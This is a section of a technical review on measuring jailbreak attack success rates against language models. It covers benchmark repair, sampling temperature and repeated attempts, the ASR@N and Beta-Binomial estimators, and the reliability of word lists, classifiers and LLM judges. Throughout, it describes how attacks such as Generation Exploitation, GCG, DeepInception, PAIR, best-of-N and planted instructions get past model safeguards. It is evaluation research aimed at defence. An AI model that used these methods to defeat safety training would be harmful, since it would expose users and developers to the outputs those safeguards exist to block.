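On another benchmark, MCPTox, Karamchandani and colleagues did the opposite and gave harmless-sounding tools threatening names. The success rate on GPT-5-mini fell by 11 points, but the new names were also longer and had more parts. Neutral names with the same length and form still lowered the rate by 8.5 points, so most of the drop did not require threatening words. On the third benchmark, AgentDojo, in which attackers misuse ordinary tools, a threatening name changed the success rate by only half a point, but it lowered the agent's performance on legitimate tasks that needed the tool by 5.4 points.

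Alarming language can therefore lower a success rate by a lot, but the size of the effect varies between tests, so a team can't correct an old result by adding a fixed number of points.

### What fixed public suites are good for

A fixed suite makes a result repeatable. If two laboratories send the same prompts to the same model under the same settings and get different rates, they know the prompts did not cause the difference. Nguyen and colleagues could compare eight attacks on three models partly because every attack started from the same 50 requests. Contamination hardly matters for some questions. Wan and colleagues collected one set of responses to AdvBench and had different graders judge them, and that comparison is useful even if the model has seen the requests before.

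Publishing prompts also lets outsiders check them. Chouldechova and colleagues could examine the 160 prompts because Chu and colleagues had published them, and Golchin and Wetter could count near copies in AdvBench because it is public. When a company reports a 2% success rate on a secret set of prompts, outsiders can't tell whether those prompts are harmless or repetitive too.

Results can be consistent even when the prompts are new. Deniz and colleagues generated their safety test from scratch three times and got nearly the same ranking of models each time. But a stable ranking is a weaker form of repeatability than getting the same rate from the same prompts.

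### Repairing a suite

Harmless prompts are the easiest fault to fix. A team can send each base prompt to several models without an attack and read every prompt that most of the models comply with. The team then compares these prompts with the policy, rewrites questions like "Can you write...?" as instructions, and moves allowed requests to the harmless controls. Deniz and colleagues had two people independently check 200 of their generated safety prompts. Both people agreed with the assigned label on 93.5% of the prompts, so even a careful process leaves some doubtful cases.

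Weighting can correct a bad mix of categories. The team calculates a rate for each category and combines them in the proportions given by its threat model:

weighted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r is the success rate in a category and w is that category's share of the attacks the team expects. If the team publishes the rate for each category, readers who expect different attacks can apply their own weights.

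Weighting doesn't make up for having too few prompts of one kind, however. Suppose a suite has 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones, but the team expects 80% of real attacks to be hard. The team can weight the results to match, but one more successful attack among the 20 hard prompts would then raise the overall rate by four points. If the suite contains groups of near-identical prompts, the team can keep one prompt from each group, or keep them all and calculate the margin of error from the groups rather than the individual prompts.

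Contamination is harder to repair because the team may not control the training data. Researchers who do control it can search for overlap. *HARC* (2026) reports that one of its training sets covered the same topics as the test attacks but shared no exact prompts with them. Exact matching misses paraphrases, though. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* avoided this problem by putting each group of near copies entirely in either the training set or the test set.

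Everyone else needs private prompts, written to the same specification as the public ones. A team can check that the two sets are equally hard by trying them on a model finished before the public suite came out. If that model fails on 20% of each set, and a newer model fails on 4% of the public prompts but 15% of the private ones, the newer model has probably benefited from training on the public prompts. The private set should include several wordings of each request, including calm ones, and the team should group the results by request.

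Private prompts also become less useful over time. Testing a model on a company's servers gives the company a copy of every prompt, which it may later use for training, so the team has to write replacements from time to time.

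## Running the attacks: attempts, settings and stopping rules

A team with a sound test suite still has to decide how many times to try each prompt, which settings the target runs under and when to stop. These decisions can raise the success rate from 10% to above 99% with the same model and prompts.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the choice is. Before picking, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

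Suppose a model can begin its answer to a forbidden request only with "Sorry" or "Sure". At temperature 1 it begins with "Sure" 1% of the time, so the odds against "Sure" are 99 to 1. At temperature 2 the odds drop to the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, and the model begins with "Sure" 9.1% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to 9,801 to 1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so this model should refuse every time.

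Two other settings limit which tokens the model can choose. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 1, the same prompt should always get the same answer, but Chouldechova and colleagues found occasional differences even then. One answer said that subliminal messages influence people's "behavior", while another said "thoughts and behaviors" but was otherwise identical. The researchers suspect that low-precision arithmetic and splitting the model across several processors caused the differences.

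### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a prompt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.01 this gives 1% for one attempt, 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

ASR@N is the share of base prompts for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Its expected value is the average of this formula over the test suite:

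ASR@N = (1/n) × [(1 − (1 − p₁)^N) + … + (1 − (1 − pₙ)^N)]

Here n is the number of base prompts, and each prompt has its own p. Two models with the same one-shot ASR can therefore have very different rates after many attempts. The table shows three invented models that all fail 10% of the time on a single attempt.

| Success probabilities across the prompts | One-shot ASR | ASR@10 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
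| Every prompt has p = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| Half have p = 0.2, half have p = 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A tenth have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An attacker who keeps retrying can get almost anything out of the first model. The third complies on the first attempt for a tenth of the prompts and never complies with the rest, even after many attempts. A developer would fix the two differently, because the third model's training missed particular requests, whereas the first model is slightly unreliable on all requests.

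The formula works only if the attempts differ. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 50 attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each base prompt, dividing by N and reporting the median. In the paper's main experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00.

A team that has stored its responses can calculate ASR@N for smaller values of N without running anything again. If k out of M stored attempts at a prompt succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is

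1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 5 successes in 50 attempts, a random 10 include a success 69% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* also reports "queries-to-first-success", the average position of the first success if the attempts come in random order. It equals (M + 1)/(k + 1), or 8.5 in this example. The paper takes the median only over prompts with at least one success, so a target that resists most prompts completely could still have a low figure.

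Studies also combine attempts in other ways, and sometimes use the same name for different methods. Suppose a team tries five templates on 100 base prompts, and each template works on a different 20 prompts. The success rate per attempt is 20%, and so is the rate for the best single template. But the share of prompts on which at least one template works is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found one study that used "Top-1" for the best single template, while Chu and colleagues used it for success on at least one attempt.

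### Generation Exploitation and GCG

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that changes the model's generation settings without changing the prompt. They compared it with GCG, which searches for a prompt suffix that makes an affirmative answer more likely. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

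Chouldechova and colleagues used the description of the experiment to count the responses. For Generation Exploitation, the experimenters drew eight responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and a classifier decided whether it was a success. For GCG, the experimenters ran the search for 500 steps, added the final suffix to the prompt and drew a single response.

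Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is close to an ASR@392, which counts a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot ASR. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG, so we can't tell from these two figures which method is better.

For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the suffixes that GCG produces, one at each of its 500 steps, and counting a prompt as a success if any of the 392 works. This would equalise the number of responses, but GCG would still need extra computation to find the suffixes.

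To measure how much the settings contributed, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts on the 7B and 13B versions of the model. This time they drew 49 responses to each prompt under every combination of settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose steadily as the settings became more random.

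The two-opening example shows how this can happen. If the model answers "Sure" to one prompt 1% of the time and to another 90% of the time at temperature 1, those rates become 9.1% and 75% at temperature 2. The average rate falls slightly, from 45.5% to 42%, but the average chance of at least one "Sure" in 50 attempts rises from 70% to 99.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. At high temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of success.

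### Asking again as a baseline

If repeated attempts alone raise the success rate, a new jailbreak ought to beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 base prompts that Chu and colleagues had written. They sent each prompt to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0 without a jailbreak, and the ASR@50 was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had allowed about 50 attempts per prompt. The best of their 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 on the same model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

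The two studies used different graders, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the graders to agree on most responses but did not check. Many of the 160 prompts were also harmless, as explained earlier, and a model will eventually answer those whatever the method. Not every attacker could repeat the experiment either, because people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't set the temperature. Still, the result casts doubt on whether most of the 17 jailbreaks achieved more than repeated attempts would have.

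Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without rewording them. None of the 50 succeeded with one response per request, according to any of the three graders. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a list of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to an LLM judge. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at roughly 42%.

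Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, and every extra response gives a grader another chance to make this mistake. But even by the lowest of these figures, the model eventually complied with about 20 requests that it had refused the first time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each unmodified request once, and also testing it with the same settings and number of responses as the attack.

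The researchers also found that the number of attempts can decide which of two attacks looks better. DeepInception wraps a request in a fixed science-fiction story, while a rewriting attack has the target itself rephrase the request over several rounds. On the open model Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded with 32% of requests and rewriting with 64%. But DeepInception had only one response per request, while rewriting had up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

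Part of that fall probably comes from losing four of the five starting points rather than from having fewer responses. The researchers ran each version only once, on 50 requests, so the exact percentages are also uncertain. These models are all obsolete, but the same mistake is possible with any model.

### How often a single attack works

The result of one attempt is weak evidence of how often an attack works. An attack that works 30% of the time will usually fail on its first try, and one that works 5% of the time will occasionally succeed.

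In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured each attack's success rate by repeating it. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times, word for word, to a second copy of GPT-4o playing a company's AI application. A third copy graded the responses. All three ran at temperature 1 with random seeds (the numbers that start the random selection of tokens).

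Most of the 384 attacks had success rates near zero, but a smaller group worked much more often. Trying each attack only once would give a similar average in expectation, but it wouldn't show whether the successes came from a few reliable attacks or many weak ones.

The researchers chose 384 attacks to keep the 95% margin of error for the overall success rate within five points. They ran each attack 50 times, for a total of 19,200 attempts. They chose 50 repetitions mainly to save computing, and they report that more repetitions hardly changed the estimates. But the success rate for an attack that succeeds in 25 of 50 attempts still has a margin of error of about 14 points. Fifty repetitions are enough to separate strong attacks from weak ones, but not to rank two attacks with success rates of 45% and 55%.

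Freenor and colleagues then looked for pairs of attacks with similar meanings but very different success rates. They showed these pairs to a model and asked it to improve the instructions for writing attacks. The new instructions produced more successful attacks than either the original instructions or instructions based on pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed on a single try. This is good evidence that the repeated measurements contained useful information, at least for the one model that served as attacker, target and grader.

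Repeating an old attack uses an attempt that could have gone to a new one, so a team looking for unknown weaknesses may prefer to try 19,200 different attacks once each.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Real attackers can automate thousands of attempts, but testing every prompt that often is expensive. Testers can instead measure each prompt's success rate p on 100 attempts and estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 as 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, but this gives answers that are too low. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, in which case the estimate would be zero. Its actual chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is above 99%.

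Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how the success probabilities are spread over all the prompts. They assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its average, α/(α + β), is the one-shot ASR. Averaging the chance of N failures over this curve gives

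ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is a standard mathematical function called the Beta function. When N is large, the share of prompts that have not yet given way shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A larger α therefore means that extra attempts pay off faster.

The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each prompt and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β under which those counts are most likely. This is the Beta-Binomial model, so called because the number of successes for any one prompt follows a binomial distribution.
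3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend it with ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if an attack succeeds on 80% of prompts within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true rates. They then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and repeated the draw five times. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut.

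As with DeepInception, the ranking reversed for ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, it beat random changes to letters and capitals when each had a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded with 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM with 75%. The random changes gained more from repeated attempts because, according to the fitted curves, they had a small chance of success on many requests, whereas ADV-LLM's success probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, as in the last row of the table above.

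In one case, ten attempts per request were enough to predict an ASR@50 of 93.05%, close to the true rate of 93.3%. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most reliable estimate of α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts. A team that can make only a limited number of attempts may therefore do better to add prompts than to repeat the ones it has.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed with a given share of the prompts. Feng and colleagues call this number "Budget@τ", where τ is the target share. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

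The predictions depend on the Beta curve fitting reasonably well. The curve passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. One of the other three had the largest error, with a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Predictions were more often too low than too high, which is the worse direction for a safety estimate.

Prompts that never work are a harder problem, because the Beta curve implies that every prompt eventually succeeds and ASR@N approaches 100%. But if a filter always blocks a tenth of the requests, the true rate can't exceed 90%. The researchers offer a version of the model with an extra term for such prompts, but with 100 attempts it is hard to tell a prompt that never works from one that works once in 10,000.

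### What happens after a thousand attempts

The shrinking factor N^(−α) is a power law. Best-of-N jailbreaking keeps sending randomly altered versions of a prompt until one works. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that the negative logarithm of this method's success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the power is fixed. He attacked two small Qwen models with 400 AdvBench requests, attempting each request 10,000 times. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it needed access to the weights. On one model, the power rose from 0.1 at the start to more than 2 after a few hundred attempts. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by about a fifth at a power of 0.1 and by 99% at a power of 2.

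Biroli proposes another model, in which extremely small success probabilities are rarer than the Beta curve implies. He fitted both models to results from 100 noisy versions of each request, using 300 responses to each version for his own model, then compared their predictions of the share of requests still unbroken after many more attempts. The Beta model was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one target and nearly 2 on the other, while his own was off by about 1.2 on both. When attacks have already succeeded on almost every request, an error of this size changes the ASR very little, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether the model will keep refusing the last few.

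Biroli also warns that the far end of such a curve may describe a single prompt. With 400 requests, once attacks have succeeded on 399 of them, the rest of the curve depends entirely on how hard the last one is. Researchers had reported a sudden acceleration at high numbers of attempts, but in his data it came from the limited number of requests.

His levels also depend heavily on the grader. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the successes his main grader reported on one model. With stricter grading, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. His model still predicted better than the Beta model under the stricter graders, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from lenient grading. But neither Biroli nor Feng and colleagues tested the strongest current models, and neither method covers an attacker who learns from each failure.

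### Attackers who adapt and runs that stop early

An attack such as PAIR uses the response to one attempt to write the next, so the attempts are not independent and p changes along the way. Suppose the success probability starts at 1% and doubles with each of five attempts, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 28%.

If each attempt had a constant 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 4.9%. The chance per attempt could also fall, for example if the target keeps the earlier requests in the conversation and refuses more often. For adaptive attacks, a team has to measure ASR@N by running the whole process to N attempts, because a prediction from the first few could be far too low or too high.

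A limit on the target model's responses covers only part of the effort in an attack. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, PAIR ran three searches of up to three rounds each, so the target wrote at most nine responses. A second model wrote each prompt, and a third judged the results. The researchers recommend reporting these extra calls, the number of searches and the stopping rule.

Many automated attacks stop as soon as the grader reports a success. This saves money and doesn't change ASR@N, because one success is enough for a prompt to count, but it does affect other calculations. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.1 and the team stops each run at the first success. If the team divides one success by the number of attempts for each prompt and averages the results, it gets about 26% instead of 10%, because runs that succeed on the first attempt count as 100%. Dividing total successes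 by total attempts avoids most of this error.

If a run stops at the first reported success, a grader that wrongly marks a failed attempt as a success ends the run early, and the attacker may miss a real success on a later attempt. Teams with the resources can run every prompt for the full N attempts and store all the responses, which also lets them apply a different grader afterwards.

### System prompts and response length

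Many products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the testing of those models, that changes to the system prompt on its claude.ai website had largely dealt with some safety problems. The company was still working on the same problems in training. Testing through the website could therefore give different results from testing the bare model, and a business that builds its own product on the model would normally have to write its own instructions.

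Feng and colleagues used no system prompt in their tests. They limited Llama 3.1 to 300 tokens per response and GPT-4.1-mini to 500. This difference is harmless for testing predictions but would complicate a comparison of the two models. A low limit can cut off an answer before it becomes useful to an attacker, or before the model withdraws it.

Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success rates fell as they allowed longer responses, and recommended using the same limit for every target. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the finding but question the remedy, because extra text at the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless unless the model takes back what it wrote. They suspect that the grader makes different mistakes on long and short texts, in which case a common limit would hide those mistakes instead of correcting them.

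### Budgets in attempts, hours and computing time

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In one test, attackers planted instructions for the model while it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

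These figures show again how much it matters that success probabilities vary between scenarios. If every attack scenario had a 17.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded long before the 200th. About a fifth had still not succeeded after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or the attempts were not independent.

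In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts. That is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the probability of success is zero. If the 200 were independent attempts at one goal, an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 200 about 5% of the time.

Evaluators who rely on human experts often report time instead. For certain malicious requests, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute, a government body, has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The UK government says the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of requests, rose from minutes to several hours.

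Hours of expert work are easier to relate to a real attacker than a success rate is. An amateur may give up after ten minutes, while a determined group can easily spend a week. Hours can also measure adaptive attacks, where counting independent attempts makes little sense.

But the result depends heavily on what the experts are trying to get. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to the effort that companies put into protecting a few categories. This 30-fold difference within a single model is nearly as large as the 40-fold difference between the two generations.

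Like the number of attempts, the time to the first success varies by chance. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour they work, and each model gets only one search. If two models were equally robust, one would still take at least 40 times as long to break as the other in about one of every 20 comparisons. Real search times probably vary less, since even a good idea takes time to work out. Still, a figure from several independent teams would be much more convincing than one from a single team. Testers who have already broken an earlier model may also be faster with the next.

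Accounts of more recent models also give the time in hours. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The security company Penligent reports that, according to the GPT-5.6 system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

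OpenAI also reports spending more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The search was large, but the hours can't be converted into a number of attempts without knowing how long each attempt took, and a more efficient search could be equally thorough in far fewer hours.

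## Grading the responses

After a red team sends its attacks, it has to grade the responses. Every kind of grader makes mistakes, and when real successes are rare, even a few false positives can multiply the reported success rate.

### Word lists and safety classifiers

The simplest grader is a list of refusal phrases. An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of them. Wan and colleagues reprint a popular list of 37 phrases, based on the one Zou and colleagues used to test GCG. It includes "I'm sorry" and "I can't assist", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A response that explained in detail how to commit a burglary would therefore count as a refusal if it contained the word "never".

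Word lists also make the opposite mistake of counting failed attacks as successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so the list counted it as a successful attack. In a test on human-labelled responses, the same kind of list counted every incoherent response as a success.

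Safety classifiers, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, differ in the text they take as input and the harms they cover. Llama Guard 3 takes the request and the response as input and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. OpenAI's Moderation tool, as Wan and colleagues used it, scores the response alone and has no category for misinformation, so it can flag a refusal that mentions bombs and pass a convincing fake news story. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier that detects toxic language, but left it out of their comparison. It flagged three of 1,040 responses and missed all 48 that a person had labelled as successes, because instructions for a crime can be written in polite language.

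A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures it marks as successes. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. Its TPR was 97%, and the published figures imply an FPR of about 16%. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the same classifier had a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 0.6%. The two studies used different responses and human criteria, and Gao used the collection on which the classifier's developers had validated it. A grader's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in a new campaign.

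### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, with no extra training. Some prompts let the model decide what counts as harmful. The shortest one that Wan and colleagues tested asks for a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 and includes the response but not the request, so the judge can't tell whether the response answers the request. Other prompts contain rules. One lists 14 kinds of harm, and another specifies that vague or very short answers don't count and that an answer to a request for a program must contain actual code.

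Written rules only help if the judge follows them. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models definitions of safety that departed from the usual ones. The models mostly kept to the boundaries they had learned in training. They were better at using new facts, such as an explanation of recent slang. Most of these tests graded requests rather than responses, but they suggest that putting an unusually strict or lenient policy in the prompt may not be enough to make a judge follow it.

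The wording of a judge prompt can change the measured attack success rate even when the definition of harm stays the same. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to grade six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the prompt, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, but only 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Grades for copyright requests varied by far the most, probably because people can disagree about whether a paraphrase breaks the rules. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was the most accurate.

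Changing the model behind the judge can have a larger effect. Gao had three small open models grade the 596 responses using the same short prompt. People had judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The three models labeled 3%, 8% and 36% harmful, because all of them missed many successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier labeled 53% harmful. Larger models might do much better, and Gao did not try to improve the prompt.

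Davis and colleagues report an even wider range. An improved version of GCG succeeded 6% of the time with one small judge and 88% with another. But each judge also guided the attack while it ran, so the two rates come from different sets of responses, and grading alone may not explain the whole gap.

### Rubrics, checklists and juries

Some graders divide the verdict into smaller questions. The StrongREJECT rubric has a judge assess whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is, then combines these assessments into a score from 0 to 1. An answer that is cooperative but empty should therefore score low. However, Davis and colleagues found that three small judges using the rubric gave plain refusals about 0.3 on average, while people gave them zero.

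JADES, a grading method from 2025, scores the parts of an answer separately and then combines the scores. Wan and colleagues note that this stricter approach lowered the reported success rates of popular attacks. But grading a response in parts does not guarantee more consistent results. Half of Zhang's prompts told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and these gave an average rate of 10.7%. The other half asked for one overall assessment and gave an average of 13.6%. Rewording a prompt without changing its design typically changed a model's rate by more than this 2.9-point difference.

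Davis and colleagues propose a different way to divide the task:

1. A language model reads only the response and writes the request that it would answer.
2. The model then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. It compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

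For the laundry detergent warning, the reconstruction might be a request for advice on keeping children safe, which doesn't match the original. With this method, the success rate of the improved GCG attack ranged from 36% to 48% across the three judges, instead of 6% to 88%. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes. When people agreed that a response had fully complied, the reconstruction won only about 57% of its comparisons.

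A checklist can show how complete the successful answers are. Shen and colleagues calculated two rates from the same multi-turn conversations. The lenient rate required one critical item, and the strict rate required all of them, including real values and concrete steps. The lenient rate was between 97.6% and 100%, and the strict rate was between 66.7% and 78.6%. Reporting only the lenient rate would hide the fact that many of the successes were incomplete.

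A jury, which is a group of models that grade the same response, applied their checklist. Models from different families took the roles of grader, critic and defender, debated the response and then voted. Alotaibi and colleagues used a simpler jury of three models and took the majority verdict. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Alotaibi and colleagues measured how often the jurors agreed but had no human labels, so they couldn't tell whether the jurors were right or shared a mistake.

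Juries can still do fairly well on recent models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a panel of three automated graders that agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts against models including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the panel missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. If 30% of attacks succeeded in each area and the panel had no false positives, it would report success rates of about 20% in biology and 27% in cybersecurity. The labels were written by red teamers rather than biologists, so some of the panel's apparent mistakes in biology may be errors in the labels.

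### Human labels and disagreement

All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct, but people also disagree and make mistakes. Gao had two people independently label 80 responses, and they agreed on 75. Gao then reviewed the other five and judged all of them harmful. In two cases, an opening that looked like a refusal had misled one of the labellers, and automated graders make the same mistake.

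Other disagreements, like the earlier one about stereotyping, come from an unsettled definition. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol is unacceptable in many Arabic-speaking countries but fine elsewhere. If three labellers from one country vote on it, they may all agree and still be wrong for users in another. A majority vote also turns a 2–1 split into a label that looks as certain as a 3–0 one. Teams that keep the individual votes can at least see which responses people found difficult.

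Simple agreement can also be misleading when nearly all responses have the same label. In a test where 5% of attacks succeed, a useless grader that always returns "failure" agrees with the human labels 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned its usual number of successes at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that always returns "failure" has a κ of 0.

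But κ can also be low when labellers agree on almost every response. Suppose one of Gao's labellers had called all 80 responses harmful and the other had called 75 harmful. They would agree on 93.75% of the responses, but chance agreement would also be 93.75%, so κ would be 0. Gao reported simple agreement for this reason.

### Eight graders on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by applying different graders to the same responses. They first checked how the 76 papers in their review, found by searching six major publication venues and archives in June 2025, defined harm and graded responses. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that did the grading, and 23 gave none. Classifiers were the most common graders, used in 39 papers, followed by LLM judges in 35, word lists in 14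 and people in 13. Some papers used more than one kind of grader.

The researchers used GCG to attack two open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the 520 AdvBench requests, which gave 1,040 responses. One of the researchers labelled them all without seeing the automated verdicts, using a criterion that combined compliance and likely harm. Eight automated graders then scored the same responses. Four of these were LLM judges, all GPT-4o with different prompts.

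| Grader | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | κ with human labels | Successes missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | .69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | .79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | .65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | .21 | 35 | 45 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 scale, no rules | 4.6% | 4.6% | .65 | 16 | 16 |
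| LLM judge, yes or no, no rules | 4.4% | 5.2% | .76 | 10 | 12 |
| LLM judge, 0–10 scale, rules | 6.3% | 6.2% | .71 | 7 | 24 |
| LLM judge, yes or no, rules | 4.4% | 4.6% | .81 | 9 | 8 |

The reported attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight graders marked 918 responses as failures and ten as successes, so they disagreed on only 112. But those 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labeled successes. The graders agreed mostly on failures, which is easy when 95% of attacks fail.

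An attack success rate can look accurate even when most of the flagged responses are false positives. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 responses, or 5.6% of the total, close to the human rate of 4.6%. Only 13 of the 58 were real successes. The 45 false positives roughly offset the 35 successes it missed. A developer who read the flagged responses to find out what to fix would mostly read refusals.

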